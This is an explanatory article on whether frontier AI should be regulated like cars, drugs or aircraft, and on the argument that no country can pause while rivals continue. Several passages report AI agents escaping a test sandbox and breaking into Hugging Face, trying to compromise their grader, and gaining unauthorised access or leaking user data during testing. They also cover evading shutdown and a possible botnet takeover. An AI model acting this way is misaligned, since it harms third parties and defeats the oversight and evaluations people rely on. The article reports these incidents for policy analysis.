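# Regulating AI development like other commerce, and the argument that no country can halt while its rivals proceed

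## What the dispute is about

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. A small number of companies train these models, and most of the leading ones are in the United States. Legislators, company heads and researchers disagree over whether governments should regulate this work, slow it or stop it. One central claim is that AI is a risky commercial product that governments can regulate as they regulate aircraft, drugs and cars. The other, the race argument, is that a state should not halt AI development because a rival would continue and overtake it. For the United States, that rival is China.

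A person can support regulating AI like other commerce and also argue that no country can halt while its rivals proceed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that frontier models should pass technical tests and audits as airplanes do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. The two positions conflict when a safety rule slows developers down.

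### How a frontier model is made, and what its makers fear

Developing an AI model begins with pretraining. A program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, until the model can predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. This takes thousands of specialised chips and weeks or months of running time. Developers call the computing power used to train, test and run models "compute". Further training follows, much of it reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as repairing a faulty program and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. Staff then test the model for skill and for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks. Employees usually start using the model inside the company before customers do. Finally, the company releases it, either by selling access over the internet, which it can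 later withdraw, or by publishing the weights, after which anyone can copy and run the model.

Internal use of AI models matters more than it once did, because the models now help to build their successors. Anthropic said in research published in June 2026 that Claude models already wrote most of the new code in its codebase, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Researchers use the term "recursive self-improvement" for AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. This is only partly happening now, since people still direct the work. Many developers worry about the full form, in which each generation designs the next without people.

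They fear both misuse and loss of control. Misuse is when a person gets a capable model to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Loss of control can happen without anyone intending harm. Training can give a model goals or behaviour that its makers did not want, which researchers call misalignment, and Nolan notes that the fault may not appear until the system has more autonomy or capability. If a misaligned model does much of the work on its successor, people have less chance of catching the fault. Amodei believes that careful development can make the risks very small, but last year he put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, according to an Associated Press report carried by the Pittsburgh television station WPXI in early December 2026. Such figures are personal judgements, and there is no method for checking them.

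### The measures, from disclosure to a ban

The proposals differ in how much they interfere with development.

| Measure | What a developer has to do | Training of more capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Report risk assessments and serious incidents to the public or a regulator | Continues |
| Audit | Let outsiders test its models and inspect its safety practices | Continues |
| Release delay | Hold a finished model back from the public | Continues |
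| Pacing | Develop at a deliberately lower speed, for example under a cap on research compute | Continues, more slowly |
| Pause or halt | Stop training more capable models, for a time or until a condition is met | Stops, and may resume |
| Permanent ban | Never build a prohibited kind of system | Stops for good at the prohibited level |

"Halting advances" covers only a pause and a permanent ban. A country could adopt every other measure in the table and its best models would still improve, though perhaps with some delay.

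Disclosure and audits achieve little unless somebody can act on a bad result. Amodei's November 2026 proposals would therefore let the government block a model's training, internal use or commercial release where the risk to the public is unacceptable (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). An audit could then lead to a delayed release or a halt for the company concerned.

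The US government has already restricted the release of AI models. Nolan reports that in the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and OpenAI had to postpone the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged it similarly capable. The administration that imposed these limits opposes slowing development. The two positions are compatible because a developer can train its next model while the last one is held back.

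Pacing is harder to define. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress" and means giving companies time to make models safe and outside evaluators time to confirm it. The Japanese report *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) says that Anthropic, for example, moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 but kept smaller research projects going. It adds that the company will postpone again if its safeguards are not good enough by then. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to improve later ones. Amodei wants a law to set that wait at 60 to 90 days and to let the regulator extend it. If the regulator could extend it without limit, the wait would amount to a pause, so the line between pacing and halting depends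 partly on how the rule is written.

Proposals for a pause differ in what would start it and what would end it. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a pause of at least six months. *Coordinated Pausing*, a scheme for frontier developers, instead ties a pause to tests for dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The Statement on Superintelligence of 2025 calls for a prohibition on AI that exceeds human ability until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely, along with strong public support. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. Because the prohibition could be lifted, it is a pause, though with demanding conditions. Senator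 Bernie Sanders has gone further with a bill that the Associated Press describes as a permanent ban on superintelligence.

A halt can also be unilateral, with one state adopting it without a matching commitment from its rivals, or joint. The race argument concerns unilateral halts. The 2023 signatories wanted a pause that would "include all key actors" and that outsiders could verify, so the race argument does not count against their proposal as written, though it does bear on whether such a pause is achievable. A ban that Congress passed alone would be unilateral until other governments followed.

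### From the 2023 letter to December 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published its letter on 22 March 2023. More than 31,000 people have signed it. The letter proposed GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, as the limit, but developers went on to train stronger ones. Amodei says the idea "made little sense back then" because models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study in the extra time. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on safety.

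In July 2026 OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing frontier development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz counts 1,224 signatories and reproduces an early tally in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's had signed, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. Though a small share of the workforce, the signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum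 grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the mood as a belief that no single company could risk slowing down alone.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed outside evaluators working inside each company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as anyone could verify it.

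President Trump rejected the idea within days. He told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. On 26 September, just after a summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, he said the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" and likened the warnings to "hoaxes", according to an Al Jazeera report that ChinaTechNews reprinted as *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). Three days later he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord is voluntary and centres on internal and external auditors who assess safety, so it belongs with the mildest measures in the table.

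The midterm elections of 3 November gave the Democrats both chambers of Congress from January 2027, as NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) reported. Trump keeps his veto, and overriding it takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and argues for stricter rules, counts at least 250 Democratic seats in the House and 56 in the Senate.

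On 19 November Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026). Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* reports the same sentence with "robust" in place of "globalist". The first wording is aimed at international rules, while the second would also cover domestic ones. A day later he said, without giving specifics, that he and Xi had agreed on "some joint guardrails", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump says he'll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026).

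In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei set out five principles for legislation, covering risk assessment, testing, resident evaluators, a limit on recursive self-improvement and the pace of progress across the industry. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a chilly reception outside Anthropic. That week or shortly after, a new group called Irreplaceable began a seven-figure campaign for a halt to all frontier development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, argues that a pause would give a slow Congress time to write good law.

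### The company heads have a stake in both claims

Much of the public case for regulation comes from people whose companies the rules would govern. Amodei acknowledges that critics accuse him of regulatory capture, in which an established firm shapes rules to its own advantage. The suspicion is plausible because a large company can spread the cost of audits over far more revenue than a newcomer can, and a law modelled on Anthropic's existing practice would require the least change from Anthropic. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, described a similar charge from Trump and his allies, who call the warnings overblown or self-serving.

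The companies also gain if governments accept the race argument, because a halt would stop them from building products they expect to sell. Amodei pairs his call for domestic rules with strong export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one). Both measures would hold back his Chinese competitors. Anthropic went public in November after warning investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests, as the Bulgarian news site Actualno reported in *Страх от загуба на контрол* ("Fear of losing control"). That month Anthropic also released two frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, a few weeks before announcing that it had postponed its next pretraining run.

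None of this settles whether the executives are right. People with no shares in the companies have reached some of the same conclusions. In a statement that the New York State Assembly (2026) published on 4 September, the lawmakers who led the drafting of three state AI safety laws said coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Trump has a stake too, since he believes the industry drives the stock market.

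## How other risky goods are regulated, and which methods AI rules borrow

In his June 2026 essay, Amodei named cars, airplanes and drugs as the best analogy for AI because all three are essential to the economy and can kill many people if companies design or operate them badly. But American law treats them differently. A car company can sell a new model without approval. A drug company has to wait until a regulator accepts its evidence, and an aircraft company needs approval for the design and again for each aircraft it builds. Regulating AI like other goods could therefore mean a light burden or a very heavy one.

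Governments use at least six methods for risky goods.

| Method | When it applies | Who must prove what | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | After someone suffers harm | The injured person proves that a defect caused the harm | The maker pays damages |
| Mandatory disclosure | Before sale and on a regular schedule | The maker reports its risks truthfully, but need not show that the product is safe | Fines for missing or false reports, while the product usually stays on sale |
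| Self-certification with recalls | At sale and throughout the product's life | The maker certifies that it meets published standards, and the regulator has to prove otherwise | A recall at the maker's expense, and fines |
| Pre-market approval | Before the first sale | The maker proves to a regulator that the product is safe | The regulator refuses, suspends or withdraws approval |
| Licence for the activity | Before the work begins | The operator proves that its staff, site and procedures are fit | The operator loses the licence and has to stop, and working without one is a crime |
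| Prohibition | Always | The government proves that someone broke the ban | Criminal penalties and seizure |

Most goods are regulated by several methods at once. A company with an approved drug still has to report side effects, and patients can sue it.

### Liability and disclosure

Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm after it happens, needs no regulator. In most American states, a person hurt by a defective product can win damages without showing that the maker was careless. Courts there are still deciding whether an AI model counts as a product. A revised European Union directive counts software, including AI, as a product, and covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

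Some legislators want to narrow the liability of AI developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026, would protect the developer of a frontier model from liability for "critical harms" if it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements would also satisfy the publication condition. A developer that met this condition would not be liable for critical harms it caused through carelessness, which is more protection than the maker of a household appliance has.

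American states have so far chosen to require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must alert the authorities within 24 hours.

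California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. Because developers write these frameworks themselves, a company with a strict one takes on more legal risk than competitors with vague ones.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but has a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting a safety incident. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 adds a requirement, starting in 2028, that outside auditors check what companies report about themselves. Amodei counts all three as transparency laws. Anthropic supported them because in 2024 and 2025 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, and he feared that detailed rules would miss the most important risks. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding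 rules.

The federal government relies on voluntary disclosure under an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026. Order 14409 set up a process for developers to share frontier models with the government before public release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The order also rules out mandatory licensing before release, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Officials have a stronger tool in export controls, as Anthropic's suspension of two models that summer showed. The controls affected the company much as a licensing rule would have, although Congress wrote export-control law to keep sensitive goods from foreign buyers, not to establish whether the goods are safe.

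### Cars: the maker certifies and the regulator recalls

Congress set up the American system for regulating car safety in 1966. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes standards for brakes, lights, seat belts and crash protection. Manufacturers test their own designs and put a label on every car certifying that it complies. NHTSA does not approve cars before they go on sale, but it buys some from dealers to test and looks for patterns in complaints and crash reports.

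A manufacturer that finds that a car breaks a standard or has a safety defect has five working days to tell NHTSA. A safety defect can be an unreasonable danger that no standard covers. The company then has to notify owners and repair the car, replace it or refund the price. If the company denies the defect, NHTSA can order a recall, but it has to prove its case if the company goes to court. Drivers keep using the cars in the meantime. The largest recall in American history covered about 67 million airbag inflators from the Japanese company Takata, some of which exploded and threw metal fragments at people in the car, killing more than two dozen in the United States.

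"Regulating AI like cars" is ambiguous because countries regulate cars in different ways. In Europe, a national authority has to approve each type of car before anyone can sell it.

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, follows the pattern of EU product-safety law, which is closer to the American system for regulating cars than to the European one. The maker of a toy or a machine checks it against the legal requirements, usually by following technical standards, then signs a declaration and adds the CE mark. For some more dangerous products, an independent testing body must agree first. National authorities can later order a product off the market. The AI Act applies this pattern to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Most developers of such systems would assess themselves, though these duties have not yet taken effect.

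The EU's separate rules for frontier models began to apply in August 2025. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", and its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The developer must also evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and must reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which includes sending the Commission a safety report by the time of release.

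A developer in the EU still does not need permission to release a frontier model. After release, the Commission can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU therefore combines disclosure with something close to a recall power, whereas SB 53 provides for disclosure and fines.

### Drugs and aircraft: approval before sale

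A drug company begins with laboratory and animal tests, which it can run without approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Before it gives the drug to a person, it sends the FDA those results and a plan for the trials. The agency has 30 days to object, and an ethics board must also approve the plan. Testing on people normally has three phases:

- In phase 1 the company gives the drug to between 20 and 100 people to find a safe dose.
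- In phase 2 it gives the drug to as many as several hundred patients, to see whether it works and what side effects it has.
- In phase 3 several hundred to several thousand patients take part, and the company usually compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment.

The FDA can halt the trials at any point. When they end, the company submits all its evidence, and the agency usually takes between eight months and a year to decide. The company has to show that the drug is safe and effective for a stated use. If the evidence is inconclusive, the drug stays off the market. After approval, the company must report serious side effects, and the FDA can withdraw the drug. Amodei says the whole process typically takes seven to eight years.

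An aircraft company applies to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) long before its aircraft is finished. The two sides first agree on which regulations the design must meet, and the FAA writes special conditions for any novel feature the regulations don't cover. They also agree on how the company will show that it meets each requirement, by calculation, ground tests or flight tests. The prototype flies under an experimental certificate, first with the company's own test pilots and later with the FAA's. For an airliner, engineers generally aim to show that any failure that would destroy the aircraft will happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

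When the FAA accepts the evidence, it issues a type certificate for the design. The factory needs a production certificate, and each aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate. A major change to the design requires a new approval. If a fault appears later, the FAA can order repairs across the fleet or ground it.

The FAA cannot check everything, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's own employees to approve work on its behalf. Boeing employees did much of this approval work for the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Reviewers later concluded that FAA staff had known too little about the flight-control software behind both crashes. The agency grounded the aircraft for twenty months.

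Amodei's June proposal copies part of this system. Any model trained with more than a set amount of compute would have to be tested by a qualified third party in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private body that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block or reverse a release, but only because of those four risks and with protection against political favouritism. Developers would also have to protect their models' weights from theft and report incidents promptly. Using outside testers avoids the arrangement the FAA had with Boeing, though private testers that depend on a few large developers for income might also be reluctant to fail them.

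Amodei's proposal differs from drug approval in how it treats unclear evidence. The FDA keeps a drug off the market until the company shows that it is safe and effective. Amodei would let the government block a model if it determines that the risks are unacceptable, which suggests that a model with ambiguous results could be sold. But he also writes that models should meet "high standards of safety" or stay off the market, which is closer to the FDA's approach. Legislators would have to choose between the two, and their choice would decide whether a developer could sell a model whose tests neither prove nor rule out a dangerous ability.

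Senator Josh Hawley's 2025 bill takes another approach to testing before release. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, it would ban anyone from deploying an advanced AI system without complying with a federal testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day. The programme would include classified evaluations and would test a model's safeguards against attacks at least as strong as those used in the real world. Officials would also prepare options for extreme cases, up to nationalisation. Developers would have to take part in the tests and hand over what the testers need, which is a weaker requirement than having to pass them.

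### Licences, resident inspectors and bans

A licence for an activity controls who may do the work and how, whether or not they sell anything. In the United States, a company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to hold enriched uranium or run a reactor, and must show that its site, security and staff are adequate. The commission permanently stations inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. Laboratories face a similar system for the most dangerous pathogens, such as the Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium. They must register with the federal government before they hold any, the FBI screens the people who will have access, and inspectors visit.

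In June, Amodei wrote that the most powerful AI systems might soon look less like airplanes and more like "weaponizable nuclear materials", which could call for harsher rules, but that it was too early to write them. By November, some of his five principles resembled nuclear regulation more than aviation regulation. The evaluators he wants inside each company would have employee-like access and work much like the inspectors at nuclear plants. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with some such evaluators.

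He proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to help build its successors. This rule, like the power he would give the government to block training or internal use, would regulate what a company does internally, so it would apply even to a model that never went on sale. An approval rule based on the FAA's would not cover these internal activities unless the law treated internal use as a kind of release.

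Regulators have rarely controlled the pace of a whole industry that makes ordinary goods, but they have slowed individual companies. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA limited Boeing to building 38 of the aircraft a month until the company improved its quality control. It raised the limit in October 2025. Boeing kept making and selling aircraft throughout, and the FAA based its decision to allow faster production on a measure of the company's own performance.

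A prohibition applies no matter how careful someone is. American law forbids anyone to make a biological weapon, even in a secure laboratory. The EU AI Act prohibits some uses of AI, including scoring people by their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, and building face-recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet. These bans do not limit how capable a model may be.

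### The Sanders-Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act concerns capability. Senator Sanders introduced it as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. The bill combines a permanent prohibition, a temporary pause, a licence for developers and approval for individual models.

The bill prohibits artificial superintelligence, which, according to The Standard, it defines as either AI that outperforms people at most kinds of mental work or AI whose actions could wipe out humanity or leave it powerless. The sponsors used a broader definition when they announced the plan on 3 September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary from that announcement, included systems that only match human performance across a broad range of domains, and systems that could easily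 be modified to do so. A court could more easily have applied the earlier wording to models that already exist.

The bill also covers systems that show warning signs. A Hong Kong report, HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, lists these as evading shutdown commands, making unauthorised cyberattacks, improving the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and recursive self-improvement. It says the bill would forbid anyone to develop, deploy, own or fund such a system. An official could argue that the ban immediately covers the models that broke into Hugging Face in July, because that was an unauthorised cyberattack. The sponsors' press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes a milder course for some cases, in which a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would supervise the removal of dangerous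 capabilities.

The pause depends on how much compute is used to train a system. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) cites the sponsors' section-by-section summary, which defines an advanced AI system as one trained on 10^25 or more operations. The Standard reports the same figure from the House bill and adds that the head of the new department would adjust it every year. The threshold is the same as the EU's and a tenth of California's. Outside estimates put GPT-4, released in March 2023, at roughly 2 × 10^25, so the pause would apply below the limit that the Future of Life Institute's letter proposed that year. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each doing about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would pass 10^25 in about three days.

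The pause would begin at once. Companies could not train, modify or fine-tune a covered system (fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of material), or deploy one they had not yet released. Released models could apparently stay in service, but developers could not retrain them to repair faults unless the law made an exception. The pause would have no fixed end date and would last until the new department was fully staffed and had set its safety rules. A government that wanted the pause to last could therefore hire slowly, and one that disliked it could hire quickly and write undemanding rules.

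After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, according to Stan. Each model would also need federal approval before deployment, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The department could have a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

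The sponsors' press release gives a prison term of up to 20 years. According to Tom's Guide, it would apply to certain company decision-makers, and to individuals outside a company, who break the law recklessly. HK01 reports that employees who do not make the decisions would instead face a ten-year ban from the industry. A company could lose its authorisation, forfeit assets and intellectual property, and be dissolved, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". They compare the prison term with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison is loose, because federal law sets a minimum of 25 years for unlawfully making an atomic weapon.

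The bill would also make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use export controls to prevent it abroad. The American pause would not depend on those agreements, so it is the kind of unilateral halt that the race argument opposes. Neither version has left committee. Ansari, an original sponsor of the House bill, wrote on 4 November that a pause should top the Democrats' agenda on their first day in control. The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill, however, because all pending bills lapse when the new Congress begins in January.

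### One model under the car, drug and aircraft rules

Suppose an American company plans to train a model using 5 × 10^26 operations. It intends to start pretraining in January 2027, finish all training in May, give its employees the model that same month, and start selling access over the internet in July. It will keep the weights to itself.

Under rules like those for American cars, the company would not have to give anyone evidence before releasing its model in July, and no official could stop the release in advance. The government would already have published standards, perhaps a limit on how much help a model may give to someone making a biological weapon. The company would run the tests itself, keep the records, certify that the model passed and start selling it the same day. If a regulator tested the model in September and found that it failed, the company would have to repair or withdraw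 it. If the company disputed the finding, the model could stay on sale until the regulator won in court.

Under drug rules, the regulator would become involved before employees used the model. A company needs the FDA's permission to give a new molecule to people, but not to make it in a laboratory, and the nearest equivalent for a model is probably its first use outside a sealed test environment. The company would therefore file its laboratory results by April, covering dangerous abilities and any sign that the model resists control, along with a plan for trials. The regulator would have 30 days to object. The first trial might involve 50 employees on an isolated network, the second a few hundred outside users, and the third several thousand, with a comparison group using an older model. The regulator could stop any of these trials, or refuse approval afterward if the evidence was inconclusive.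 If the trials took as long as drug trials, customers would get the model in 2034 or 2035, though none of the AI bills described here would require such a long delay.

The aircraft procedure would have to start in 2026, before pretraining. The company and the regulator would agree on the requirements and tests, with special conditions for anything new, such as an ability to do most of the research on the next model. Employees could use the model in May only with experimental permission. The regulator's own staff would then test it, as FAA pilots fly a prototype, and could refuse the certificate needed for the July release. The regulator would not need to check each copy, because the copies are identical. Further training after release might count as a major change and require a new approval. If a serious fault appeared in September, the regulator could order the company to switch off access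 everywhere the same day, but the company could not do this if it had published the weights.

These procedures would also have applied differently to the Hugging Face break-in, in which the models escaped during a test, not while serving customers. A regulator like NHTSA would have had no role. One like the FDA would have had a role only if the law counted the test as exposing people to the model. A licence like those held by pathogen laboratories would have applied directly, because the company would have had to prove that its test environment was secure before running the test.

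The laws due to be in force in 2027 would demand less of the same company than the drug or aircraft procedure would. The company would have to notify the European Commission in January, within two weeks of knowing that training would pass 10^25 operations. California would require a published report by the July release and regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and New York would require similar disclosures. Sharing the model with the federal government would be voluntary. After release, the Commission could restrict or withdraw the model in Europe, while US officials would have to rely on powers such as export controls.

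If Congress enacted Amodei's 60- to 90-day wait, the model could not help build its successor until July or August. The Sanders-Casar pause would prevent the company from starting in January.

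## Where the comparison with ordinary goods holds and where it breaks

Critics of AI rules say that frontier models differ from cars, drugs and aircraft in ways that would make the usual methods of regulation fail. Some of their objections concern the models themselves, such as the lack of an agreed safety test. Others, such as the harm caused by delay, apply to every regulated product, and the dispute is over whether they matter more for AI.

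### There is no agreed test of a model's safety

Aircraft regulators can demand strong evidence because engineers understand how aircraft fail. Nobody could fly enough hours to show that a catastrophic failure happens less than once in a billion hours. If a system runs for n independent hours without failing, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n per hour (at 95% confidence), so the test would take three billion hours without a failure. Engineers instead test the parts and combine the results. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours.

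AI developers cannot calculate a model's chance of failure from its parts, because they have no list of parts with known failure rates and copies of one model do not fail independently. The law firm analysis Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that about 1,200 agents (models carrying out tasks on a computer by themselves) took part in the test behind the Hugging Face break-in. Roughly 95% of them ran the same internal OpenAI model, and hundreds joined the attack. They also tried to compromise the system that was grading them, so a good score would have meant little. Volkswagen's diesel cars also cheated on emissions tests, but engineers had deliberately programmed them to cut emissions when they detected a test.

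Regulators of other goods did not wait for the science to mature, however. The US government began certifying aircraft in 1927, but engineers did not fully understand how repeated flights weaken a pressurised cabin until two Comet airliners broke up in 1954. The FDA approved lithium for mania in 1970 although nobody could explain how it worked. The agency relied on trials, which can measure a drug's effects even when its mechanism is unknown.

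Trials would work for some AI risks. Testers can measure how much a model helps volunteers plan a mock biological attack, because the volunteers resemble the people a regulator worries about. But if the model doesn't help, the testers may just have prompted it badly. Loss of control is harder to test because the danger is what a model would do with more access than any safe test can give it.

With weak tests, many results will be inconclusive, so most cases will depend on whether the burden of proof is drug-style or car-style. Rules on pace also have a measurement problem. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI training, argued on the podcast ChinaTalk that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers pacing to a pause.

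### A general model has no stated use

The FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its risks for a particular use. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in at least 10,000 children around 1960, yet the agency approved it in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy, with strict precautions against pregnancy. A regulator can't weigh benefits and risks this way for a model that writes software, tutors children and answers medical questions. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, sorted systems by use, and legislators had to add a chapter on general-purpose models.

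But ordinary regulation is less tied to stated uses than the objection implies. Doctors may lawfully prescribe a drug for a use that the FDA never approved, and one study of American prescriptions found that they did so about a fifth of the time. Regulators can also list harms instead of uses, as Amodei does with his four risks. The tester then checks whether the model gives serious help with, for example, a biological weapon, regardless of what most customers want it for.

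A list of harms leaves out the benefits, which matter when the same skill serves both attack and defence. A model that finds flaws in software can help a criminal break in or help the owner fix them first. In 2026 Anthropic gave a model called Mythos Preview only to members of a consortium that scans critical infrastructure for weaknesses, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. This resembles the rule that only some people may obtain a prescription drug. The restriction also gives the members an advantage over their competitors, and AI Central cites an analysis that it could break antitrust law.

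### Harm can occur before any sale

Product rules usually take effect at or shortly before the sale, but several AI incidents in 2026 happened before that stage. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* lists four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during testing. It also lists three companies that Google's Gemini hacked during tests in May. OpenAI has admitted that its agents leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users and broke into a non-public Australian government health portal.

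The comparison with cars fails here, but governments have long regulated dangerous work as well as dangerous products. In 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, who were at risk whether or not they bought its products. Most countries now require permits for chemical plants, and inspectors may visit them. AI development fits this pattern of regulation fairly well.

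Inspecting an AI company would be harder in one respect than inspecting a chemical plant, where the inspector can find the tank. A dangerous training run looks much like any other work on the same chips, so the inspector would need access to internal records. Amodei's resident evaluators would have that access. Aditya Sinha, a public policy professional, objects in The New Indian Express that bank examiners work for the banking supervisor, while the company would invite and contract with these evaluators and keep a "narrow" power to redact what they publish. A statute could remove that weakness by having the government appoint and pay them.

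### Nobody can recall open weights

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can only ask people to delete them. Users can also retrain an open model to remove its refusals, so safeguards that passed a test before release may be gone a week later.

Incomplete recalls are a bigger problem for AI models than for cars, because a criminal would seek out a faulty model, while no driver wants a faulty airbag. The usual reply, that owners never bring in many recalled cars either, is therefore weak. Rules for releasing living things are a better precedent. American regulators require a permit before a company releases genetically modified mosquitoes, since nobody could collect them afterwards. By the same reasoning, a regulator could approve a model for sale over the internet but refuse permission to publish its weights. Such a rule would apply only to developers within the country's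 jurisdiction.

Open weights also complicate liability. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) asks who should pay if a business builds an agent on an open model and runs it on a cloud service, and the agent then harms another company. The business is the easiest defendant to identify, but it may know the least about why the model misbehaved.

### David Sacks's case that liability is enough

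David Sacks argues that AI companies already have strong reasons to be careful. He is a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI adviser until the spring of 2026 and co-chairs the president's council of science advisers. In a post on 13 September, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reprinted, he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they "face massive product-liability exposure" if their models enable a damaging cyberattack. He also said that customers punish unpredictable models, and that the two companies lead the field and can slow down without anyone's permission. Three days later he said that new regulation was unnecessary, according to Mint's *Trump adviser Sacks says AI fears driven by fear-mongering playbook*.

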